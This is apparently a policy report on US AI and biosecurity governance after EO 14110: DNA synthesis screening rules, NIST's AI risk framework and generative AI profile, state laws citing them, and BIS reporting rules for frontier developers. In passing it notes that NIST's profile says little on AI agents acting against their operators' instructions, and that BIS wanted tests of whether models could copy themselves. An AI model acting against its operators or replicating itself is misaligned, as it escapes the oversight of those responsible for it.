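Noem abolished the board instead. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) lists it with bodies on tribal affairs, science and critical infrastructure. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* dates the notice to 12 March. Noem cited the authority of EO 14217, Trump's February order on reducing the federal bureaucracy, rather than EO 14179. The board is one of the few products of EO 14110 with a clear official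 end, which came as part of a general cut in committees.

### The National Academies study

EO 14110 also directed the Defense Department to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government. The Academies published the study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025, after the order was revoked.

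The committee had a narrower subject than DHS and did not cover chemical weapons. The National Academies describe its task as covering AI tools for biological design and the datasets used to train them, with a focus on transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics.

The committee was fairly reassuring about present dangers. It judged that biological models had a limited ability to predict pathogenesis, or how an organism causes disease. A University of Virginia researcher's post, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), reproduces the main figure, which compares two risky uses of AI tools that differ in how complex a design the user would have to produce. A committee member wrote for The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was somewhere between the "dire" and "utopian" accounts.

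The limit comes from data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was trained on about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, and few other areas of biology have comparable data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), from the same series of posts, explains that the committee therefore treated new biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities. An agency that wants early warning can watch for large, well-organised datasets on dangerous properties, which are likely to appear before a model that can use them.

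This supports the policy that *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) singles out for praise. Blanket restrictions would burden useful research because of dangers that may never arise. Under an "if-then" approach, the government would decide in advance which developments would change the risk, and respond if one occurred. The advantage is that restrictions would be tied to evidence, but the approach only works if someone monitors for those developments. It could also miss progress that does not depend on new data, such as a general language model getting better at explaining existing research to a novice.

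*AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) announced the National Academies study as a way to gain the benefits of AI in biotechnology while reducing misuse. That emphasis could appear in a Trump administration document, but the study's fourth chapter opens with references to EO 14110 and Biden's national security memorandum on AI.

The committee could finish because it did not work for the administration. The Defense Department and the Army Research Office supported the study, and the National Academies also used their own funds. Officials do not control the text, which was still free to read online in December 2025. Because the study is independent, it also does not commit the government to anything, and its front matter includes the usual disclaimer that its conclusions may not reflect the sponsors' views. The DHS office, by contrast, could have put its own advice into practice,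 but the advice lost its sponsor when the office closed.

### Who assesses the risk now

CAISI, a centre within NIST, now leads federal testing of AI models for CBRN risk. A hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026) lists this testing among the centre's tasks, and IFP, a Washington think tank, calls the centre the government's main hub for understanding advanced AI.

The White House backed this role in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has sections on keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models and on biosecurity. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the White House accepted that frontier systems might eventually help people design new biological or chemical threats. It wanted the centre to lead the evaluations, working with developers and with agencies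 that specialise in cyber, CBRN and explosives risks. CWMD was one such agency when the plan came out, but Congress split it up within a year.

The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the passage as important work and notes that Biden's national security memorandum contained a similar provision. Trump's officials therefore kept the policy but moved the centre of expertise further from DHS. One difficulty, according to the guide, is that most frontier systems are large language models, which pose different biosecurity risks from models trained on biological data.

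A university laboratory can build a biological model without being a frontier developer or having a testing agreement with the centre. DHS had considered both frontier and biological models, and the National Academies committee concentrated on the biological ones. The Action Plan's passage on evaluation covers frontier systems, and it is not clear that any agency has taken on monitoring the biological tools and datasets where the committee expected the first warning to appear.

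## The framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA

Someone who uses AI to plan a biological weapon still has to obtain the genetic material, and the companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply it. In EO 14110, Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening these companies' customers and orders. The framework remained in place after EO 14110 was revoked, but a later Trump order meant to tighten the rules left the framework's status in doubt for 18 months.

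### Why suppliers check orders

Laboratories buy DNA and RNA, together called nucleic acids, from companies that build the molecules to a sequence the customer sends. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first precautions to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers could choose whether to use it.

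Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes the screening process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier checks each order for sequences linked to pathogens, toxins or other hazards. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, but compliance is voluntary. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning down a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win business from suppliers that screen.

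According to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*, a White House FAQ on EO 14110 presented the funding condition as a way to "manage risks potentially made worse by AI".

It is harder to say how much AI has added to the danger. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. But an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that language models frequently gave novices incorrect advice during a 2025 laboratory study. Newer models may do better. The case for screening is strong either way, because checking an order works regardless of where the customer got the idea.

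### What the 2024 framework asked for

OSTP released the framework on 29 April 2024, two days after Biden's deadline. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* counts six actions for suppliers. They correspond to the duties listed in a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*:

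- attest that they follow the framework
- screen the sequences that customers order
- screen the customers
- report suspicious orders to the FBI
- keep records of orders
- meet basic information security requirements

The framework's formal requirements applied to buyers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the preparedness office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that recipients of federal life-science funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that complied. The same condition applied to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A supplier with no federally funded customers could ignore the framework, though OSTP, the White House office, said in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) that it expected other research funders to adopt the requirements.

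OSTP gave the funding agencies 180 days, until 26 October 2024, to impose the condition. On 22 November, the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) explained to the department's grant officers how to apply it. The six duties started on 26 April 2025 for suppliers to federally funded laboratories.

The framework's main weakness was that suppliers attested to their own compliance. The CDC drew up a form for this but allowed suppliers to use a different format.

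### Why Trump reopened it

Revoking EO 14110 in January 2025 removed only the president's instruction to impose the funding condition. The start date for suppliers passed on 26 April. On 5 May, Trump signed EO 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework.

The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), is mainly about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Trump accused the Biden administration of overseeing this work too loosely and of funding life-science research in China and other countries with weak oversight. He made no specific complaint about the screening framework, but he wanted its successor to be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". The word "verifiable" suggests that he objected to self-attestation.

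The White House had called EO 14110 onerous, but Trump ordered tougher enforcement for DNA screening. Grant recipients would have to agree that their compliance affects the government's decisions to pay them, which exposes them to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. An institution that broke the rules could lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

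Trump also wanted to extend screening beyond federally funded work. He gave OSTP 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop a strategy for this and send him a legislative proposal covering any powers the government lacked. The White House does not seem to have published either.

### A rule in limbo

EO 14292 does not suspend the 2024 framework, although it provides for the suspension of some gain-of-function research. In it, Trump told agencies to make sure that grantees bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed "the updated Framework", which did not yet exist.

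| Period | President's instruction to funding agencies | Framework in existence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 to 20 January 2025 | EO 14110: require grantees to use suppliers that follow the framework | 2024 framework |
| 20 January to 5 May 2025 | None | 2024 framework |
| 5 May 2025 to 5 November 2026 | EO 14292: require grantees to use suppliers that follow the updated framework | 2024 framework, awaiting replacement |
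| From 5 November 2026 | EO 14292, as before | 2026 policy, phased in until October 2027 |

Outside groups advised OSTP before its deadline of 3 August 2025. *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), from the EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, recommended regular updates to screening standards. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Weathers (2025) praised the order but wanted the requirements written into law so that they would not change with each administration.

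The deadline passed without a new framework. In September 2026, the HHS page on the 2024 framework still carried a notice that departments would revise or replace it, with no mention of an interim rule. HHS also kept its older guidance online. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* sets out that guidance's recommendations for suppliers, customers and manufacturers of benchtop machines. Suppliers could follow the recommendations in the meantime, but the guidance does not require them to.

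Other institutions did little to clear up the confusion. The Energy Department's 2024 instructions were still on its website in March 2026. Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, written for the university's researchers, quotes the 90-day instruction and calls the framework itself an executive order. The *Implementation Update* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of life-science research, promises further news and encourages researchers to assess their own portfolios.

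Some suppliers continued to declare that they complied with the framework. In June 2025, Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* stated that the company complied and would update the statement if the framework changed. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* made a similar declaration in September, a month after the deadline for replacing the framework.

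The confusion grew when a stricter stage of the screening standard came due on 13 October 2026. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), suppliers would have to start identifying sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those that resembled entries on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. The White House then replaced the framework 23 days after the deadline. A supplier that had paid to meet the October standard may have to pay again to meet the new one.

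Many suppliers already screened voluntarily, so the gap probably had little effect on how they handled orders. There seem to be no public figures on whether other suppliers stopped screening or put off starting. The gap more clearly delayed checks on suppliers' claims. In July 2026, more than a year after the 2024 duties took effect, Gammack still described the arrangements as "largely an honor system".

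Trump's order had a similar effect on another 2024 policy, which covered research on dangerous pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had prepared for that policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed the order. He asked for a replacement within 120 days. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

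### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, sets out the main changes.

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
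|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| Proof that suppliers comply | Their own attestation | Certification as an "Adherent Supplier"; screening tools verified by NIST |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
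| Enforcement | Condition of funding | Also loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and False Claims Act liability |

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and red-team both the screening tools and the suppliers. It already had a programme on the subject, described in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. The new policy gives NIST much more influence over companies than its AI guidelines do, because a supplier that fails to qualify loses its federally funded customers.

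Specialists gave the policy qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in the journal *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The article describes the earlier rules as voluntary, although the 2024 framework was on paper a condition of federal funding, a sign that it had little force by the time the White House replaced it.

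The record therefore supports the administration's claim that it strengthened the rules, at least for federally funded research. It also supports the charge that the old rules were suspended, but only in practice, because neither EO 14292 nor the HHS notice formally suspended them. The administration could have avoided most of the confusion by adding one sentence that kept the 2024 framework in force until its replacement was ready.

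The new policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, with the last in October 2027, about two and a half years after suppliers' duties under the 2024 framework began. Neither the *Science* summary nor NTI explains whether suppliers must keep following that framework until then.

In May 2025, NTI's *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* welcomed EO 14292's plan to strengthen screening but warned that other parts of the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. Specialists' main objection to the new policy is its scope. NTI says it still depends on federal funding and leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. The White House wants to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that the policy has no mechanism to enforce this. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also objected to the scope and found some of the wording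 vague, but thought the policy would make misuse harder.

NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy said the agency had a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. Esvelt expected a heavy workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supported screening but wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

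### The bills in Congress

Legislation could apply to private buyers and would be harder for a later president to undo. The idea predates Trump's second term. A January brief by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) traces it to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill associated with Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey that first proposed mandatory standards. The brief also cites a letter to the White House from five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress, and credits both Biden's AI order and Trump's biology order with building momentum.

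Two bills were before Congress in late 2026:

- *S. 3741*, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced on 29 January. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that it would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers. It would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools.
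- *H.R. 10197*, a bipartisan House bill introduced on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

AI companies have become some of the most prominent supporters of a law requiring screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA orders. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, calls for both to be mandatory, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Three weeks later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) quoted the open letter's warning about AI in a letter raising the risks of synthetic nucleic acids with Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director.

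The AI companies' support is partly self-interested, since screening puts the burden of stopping an attacker on another industry. DNA suppliers that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on their competitors. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture and congressional gridlock among the risks. But the interests of careful suppliers and the public largely coincide, because without a common rule, a supplier can profit from skipping the checks. Hopkins also suggests that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

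California has its own bill, AB 1864. Gammack welcomes it but would prefer a national law, because differing state rules would be hard to administer.

NTI wants Congress to combine the two federal bills into one that covers every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test the screening tools, including against sequences designed by AI. Neither bill seems to have passed either chamber. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

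## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

NIST's two best-known AI guidance documents have different origins. Congress ordered the AI Risk Management Framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed EO 14110. In that order, Biden told NIST to write a companion for generative AI, which NIST published in July 2024 as AI 600-1. Both documents are final and voluntary. The White House asked for changes to the framework in July 2025, and NIST has confirmed that it is revising the framework, but no new version seems to have appeared.

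### How the framework works

In the act, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for trustworthy AI and to update it periodically. NIST spent 18 months on the work and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. NIST lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system. Such a system should work accurately and consistently, be safe, withstand attacks and recover from them, protect privacy, and keep harmful bias under control. People should also be able to find out who is responsible for it, how it works and what its output means. NIST warns that these qualities can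 conflict. For example, privacy-protecting techniques can make a system less accurate when there is little data.

The practical part of the framework consists of four functions:

- *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies to all its AI work.
- *Map* establishes what a system is for, who is involved and what could go wrong.
- *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks.
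- *Manage* covers deciding which risks to deal with first, and how.

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees. Under Govern, it decides who can approve the chatbot. Under Map, it identifies two risks: wrong answers about fees and a leak of account data. Under Measure, it estimates that the chatbot will handle 50,000 conversations a month, that 2% will contain a mistake, and that one mistake in 20 will cost a customer $40. The expected loss is $2,000 a month. A leak has a 0.1% chance in any month but would cost $5 million, so the expected loss is $5,000 a month. Under Manage, the bank would probably work on the leak first because its expected loss is higher.

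These numbers are invented. NIST lets each organisation, including the bank, set its own "risk tolerance" within the law and the rules of its industry. Its firmest advice is that when a risk is unacceptable, as catastrophic risks are, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage it.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

A "profile" adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks that the technology creates or makes worse.

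| Risk | NIST's concern |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of computing resources |
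| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional attachment to it, or unjustified aversion |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
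| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and components that nobody can trace or has properly vetted |

The list reflects the evidence available in mid-2024. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems and planned to consider them in later updates. It focused its advice on governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and the disclosure of incidents because the public working group that advised it had focused on them. An organisation that uses the profile for AI agents in 2026 will therefore find little on agents that act against their operators' instructions.

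### From CBRN risk to suggested actions

NIST was cautious in its claims about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Research at the time had found that language models gave "minimal assistance" with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provided. Making and using a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST was more concerned about specialised biological and chemical design tools, which might eventually help someone design a new harmful agent. It recommended monitoring what AI tools could do and what data and equipment they could connect to.

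Six months later, NIST acknowledged in the second draft of AI 800-1 that the best models often matched human experts on the simpler chemical and biological tests. The profile still contains the more reassuring 2024 assessment.

The profile tags its more than 200 suggested actions by risk category, so an organisation worried about CBRN misuse can search for the actions that address it. Each action's code shows where it belongs in the framework. GV-1.3-003, for example, is the third action under Govern 1.3, which is about matching the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance.

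At least 13 actions under Govern carry the CBRN tag. In the order in which a developer would need them, the main ones are:

1. Before developing a highly capable model, write a test plan and a response policy, with periodic checks for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities (GV-1.3-003).
2. Work out how people might attack or misuse the system (GV-3.2-005), and involve national security professionals if it may threaten national security (GV-2.1-004).
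3. Set minimum thresholds that the system must meet before anyone approves its release (GV-1.3-002).
4. Test its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release and regularly afterwards, using internal and external evaluators (GV-1.2-002).
5. Prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable (GV-1.3-007).
6. Protect employees who reasonably report a serious danger to the public (GV-2.1-005).

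An auditor can check whether a company has these plans and when it wrote them, but the profile does not specify the test questions or the threshold. The first step calls for periodic checks of whether "the model may misuse CBRN information", although NIST presumably meant misuse by people with the model's help.

The third step matters because NIST later dropped its thresholds from AI 800-1. The profile's advice is vaguer, because "minimum threshold" may refer to general performance, but the profile is final.

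### What the White House wanted removed

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department, through NIST, revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). The recommendation is in a section on free speech, where the White House argues that the AI systems the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

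The recommendation does not match the framework well. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The framework discusses environmental harm, sustainability and the energy that computing uses, but does not seem to mention climate change by name. The clearest match is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

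The profile contains much more of what the White House objected to than the framework does. Information integrity is one of its twelve risks, and NIST's examples include a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly pushed down the stock market. The profile also cites an estimate that the carbon emissions from training one language model can equal those of 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco. White House officials may have had the profile in mind, or treated the framework and the profile as one document.

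How much NIST has to change depends on how it reads the word "references". If it deletes only the named terms, it can reword Govern 3 and a few sentences elsewhere. If it removes the subjects, the profile would probably lose its sections on information integrity and environmental impacts, and perhaps much of the one on bias. The law firm Arnold & Porter had the larger change in mind when it warned, in an alert also called *America's AI Action Plan*, that companies using the framework might have to supplement it if they still wanted protection against these risks.

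The narrower reading seems more sensible, partly for legal reasons. In the 2020 act, Congress asked NIST for common definitions of several aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness and bias. NIST could describe them differently, but a framework that ignored them would be hard to reconcile with the statute. In the same section of the plan, the White House also wants NIST's centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, which is a question about information integrity.

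Elsewhere in the plan, the White House lists the lack of "clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the reasons industries such as health care have been slow to adopt AI. That is an argument for keeping a framework companies already know.

### A revision that has not appeared

ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports a letter of 13 February 2026 from the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations. The groups understood that the Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications" to the framework and urged it to preserve the core structure and functions. They valued the framework's "common language" and its usefulness to companies across different jurisdictions, and said many companies had invested heavily in adopting it.

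In June 2026, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* carried the clearest official statement about the framework's status: "The AI RMF 1.0 is being revised." The page gave no date or list of changes, and still offered version 1.0 and the generative AI profile. NIST's resource centre was still showing the text of version 1.0 in August. As of late 2026, NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the revision.

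NIST has announced nothing specific about revising or withdrawing the generative AI profile, and its publications site still listed the document in April 2026 (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). The profile's introduction still says that NIST wrote it "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order", and the profile takes its definition of generative AI from that order.

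NIST has continued to build on the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, an area where Biden had also wanted DHS to use the framework. In August, NIST introduced AI 200-2, its draft method for testing AI systems, as a response to the framework's call for one.

When the revision comes, its version number should indicate how large NIST considers the changes. In 2023 NIST promised to number minor revisions 1.1, 1.2 and so on, and to change the first number only for major ones. It also promised a table recording the date and description of every change. The first number also applies to the companion documents, so a version 2.0 would probably mean a new generative AI profile. NIST had planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, but it is unclear whether the current revision will include one.

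Changing the framework's structure would be more disruptive than changing its wording, because others have built on its numbering. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a voluntary version for the financial industry that a Treasury-led partnership completed in February 2026. This version has 230 controls under NIST's four functions. Its Govern 1.1.1, on keeping up with applicable laws, corresponds to NIST's Govern 1.1, on legal requirements. If NIST deleted Govern 3 and renumbered the rest, banks would have to redo part of this mapping. They would also need a new place for Govern 3.2, which covers human oversight of AI and has little to do with diversity.

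### How three states refer to national standards

Some state legislatures have given NIST's voluntary guidance a role in law. The table describes the laws of Texas and California, both in force since 1 January 2026, and Colorado's law as passed in 2024.

| Law | Role of outside standards | Document named | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Part of a defence for a company that discovers its own violation | The generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | "Most recent version" |
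| Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205) | A measure of whether a company's risk programme is reasonable; also part of a defence | The AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework | "Latest version" |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | A subject that large developers must address in a published safety framework | None; the act refers to national and international standards in general | Not specified |

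The Texas act prohibits a fairly short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot correct. A company can avoid liability if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile.

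Texas chose the profile over the framework itself, which is odd because the act also covers non-generative systems, such as software that scores loan applications. A company with such a system might prefer to rely on another recognised framework, which the act allows. It is also unclear what "substantially complies" means for a set of voluntary suggestions, since NIST points out that not every action applies to every organisation.

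Colorado's act has a wider scope. It requires companies that use AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs or housing, to run a risk management programme, which is judged partly against NIST's framework. A company that finds and fixes a violation can also defend itself by showing that it followed the framework. But legislators postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 while they debated rewriting it. It is uncertain whether the 2024 wording was still law in late 2026, so a company should check the current text before relying on this defence.

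California gives companies more choice. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks explaining how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and they must follow those frameworks. They could cite NIST's profile but do not have to.

AI 800-1, which is still a draft, has no comparable role in any of the three laws.

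### What a federal revision would do to a company

Texas and Colorado refer to the newest version, so NIST can change what a company has to show without a vote in the state legislature. For example, a Texas company might discover a violation on 15 February while following the 2024 profile, NIST might publish a revised profile on 1 March, and the attorney general might sue the company in June. The Texas act does not make clear which version would count. The version available when the company found the violation would be the fairest choice, but the company could not be certain that a court would agree.

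If NIST only deleted passages, most companies would be safe, because a company that followed the longer text has usually done everything in the shorter one. Additions would be riskier, because companies would have to adopt new practices quickly or show that they complied without them. Neither Texas's defence nor Colorado's gives companies a transition period after a federal revision.

Colorado's act is mainly about discrimination by AI systems. If NIST removed much of its advice on bias, companies following the "latest version" of its framework would get less help preventing the harm the act targets, though they would still have to use reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The 2024 act also lets the state's attorney general designate a different framework, which companies could follow instead.

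Retitling the profile could also cause legal trouble. Texas law cites it by its full title, and Trump's September 2026 order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in new documents. A court would probably accept a retitled edition as the most recent version, but a lawyer for the state could argue otherwise.

If NIST withdrew the 2024 profile without replacing it, the profile would arguably remain the most recent version NIST had published, even if NIST no longer endorsed it. A company could avoid this dispute by also following ISO/IEC 42001, though that would cost more.

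A fixed reference, such as "AI 600-1, July 2024", would have given companies certainty but would have become outdated. It would also have avoided a constitutional objection. Some state courts have refused to let legislatures adopt future federal standards in advance, reasoning that this gives lawmaking power to someone else. Texas and Colorado reduce the risk of that objection by accepting other frameworks.

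In California, a federal revision would not by itself put a company in breach. The company would have to consider the revision in its next safety framework review, which the act requires at least once a year, and publish a justification for any material change to the framework. Until then, it would have to follow its existing framework. A developer that had promised to follow the 2024 profile, identified by date, would still have to follow that version. If it had promised to follow "current NIST guidance" instead, it would face much the same uncertainty as a company in Texas.

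### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws directly. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on them, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The Action Plan then recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, while respecting states' right to pass "prudent" laws. When he announced the plan, Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" regulating the industry, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

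In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and specifically criticised Colorado's rules on discrimination. An executive order cannot cancel a state law on its own, and Congress does not seem to have passed a general override by late 2026.

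The Commerce Department must identify burdensome state laws while its own agency, NIST, maintains the documents that help companies comply with them, which puts the administration in an awkward position. If NIST withdrew the profile, companies in Texas would lose a convenient defence, but the state's prohibitions would remain. If Congress overrode the state law, it could remove both the prohibitions and the defence, and companies would then have little legal reason to follow the profile unless Congress wrote it into the federal standard.

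## Developers' reports to the government and the rules for agencies' own AI

Biden also used measures with more force than NIST's voluntary guidance. Under EO 14110, the Commerce Department made AI developers report on their most powerful models, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. In October 2024, Biden gave the AI Safety Institute further tasks in a national security memorandum. Trump ended the reporting requirement and replaced the OMB rules and the memorandum with his own.

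### The duty to report

Biden told the commerce secretary to require reports from two groups. Companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or planned to, had to report on their training work, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

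Nobody can measure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the duty depended on computing power. The first thresholds, counted in single steps of arithmetic, were:

- 10²⁶ operations to train a general model
- 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences
- 10²⁰ operations a second for a computing cluster

At its theoretical top speed, a cluster at the threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Clusters rarely come close to that speed, and at a third of it, training would take about five weeks. Building such a cluster in 2024 would have taken roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

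A company can calculate these numbers before training, so the rule is easy to apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer with more efficient methods can build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. This survey appears to be the only way the government collected reports under EO 14110. BIS does not seem to have published how many companies answered, and the Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to disclose such answers.

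### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS wanted to turn the survey into a regular duty, and published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have worked as follows:

1. Four times a year, a company emails BIS if it has started a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to within six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, which it must answer within 30 days.
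3. The company has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.
4. A company with nothing more to report confirms this for seven quarters and can then stop.

A company planning a large training run for September, for example, would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS planned to survey developers of biological models separately.

BIS had to ask about the subjects Biden had listed, but it could add others. It was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help non-state groups make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. The rule set no safety standard, and BIS could not have used it to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

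BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may have been low, but it does not fit well with the White House's description of EO 14110 as onerous.

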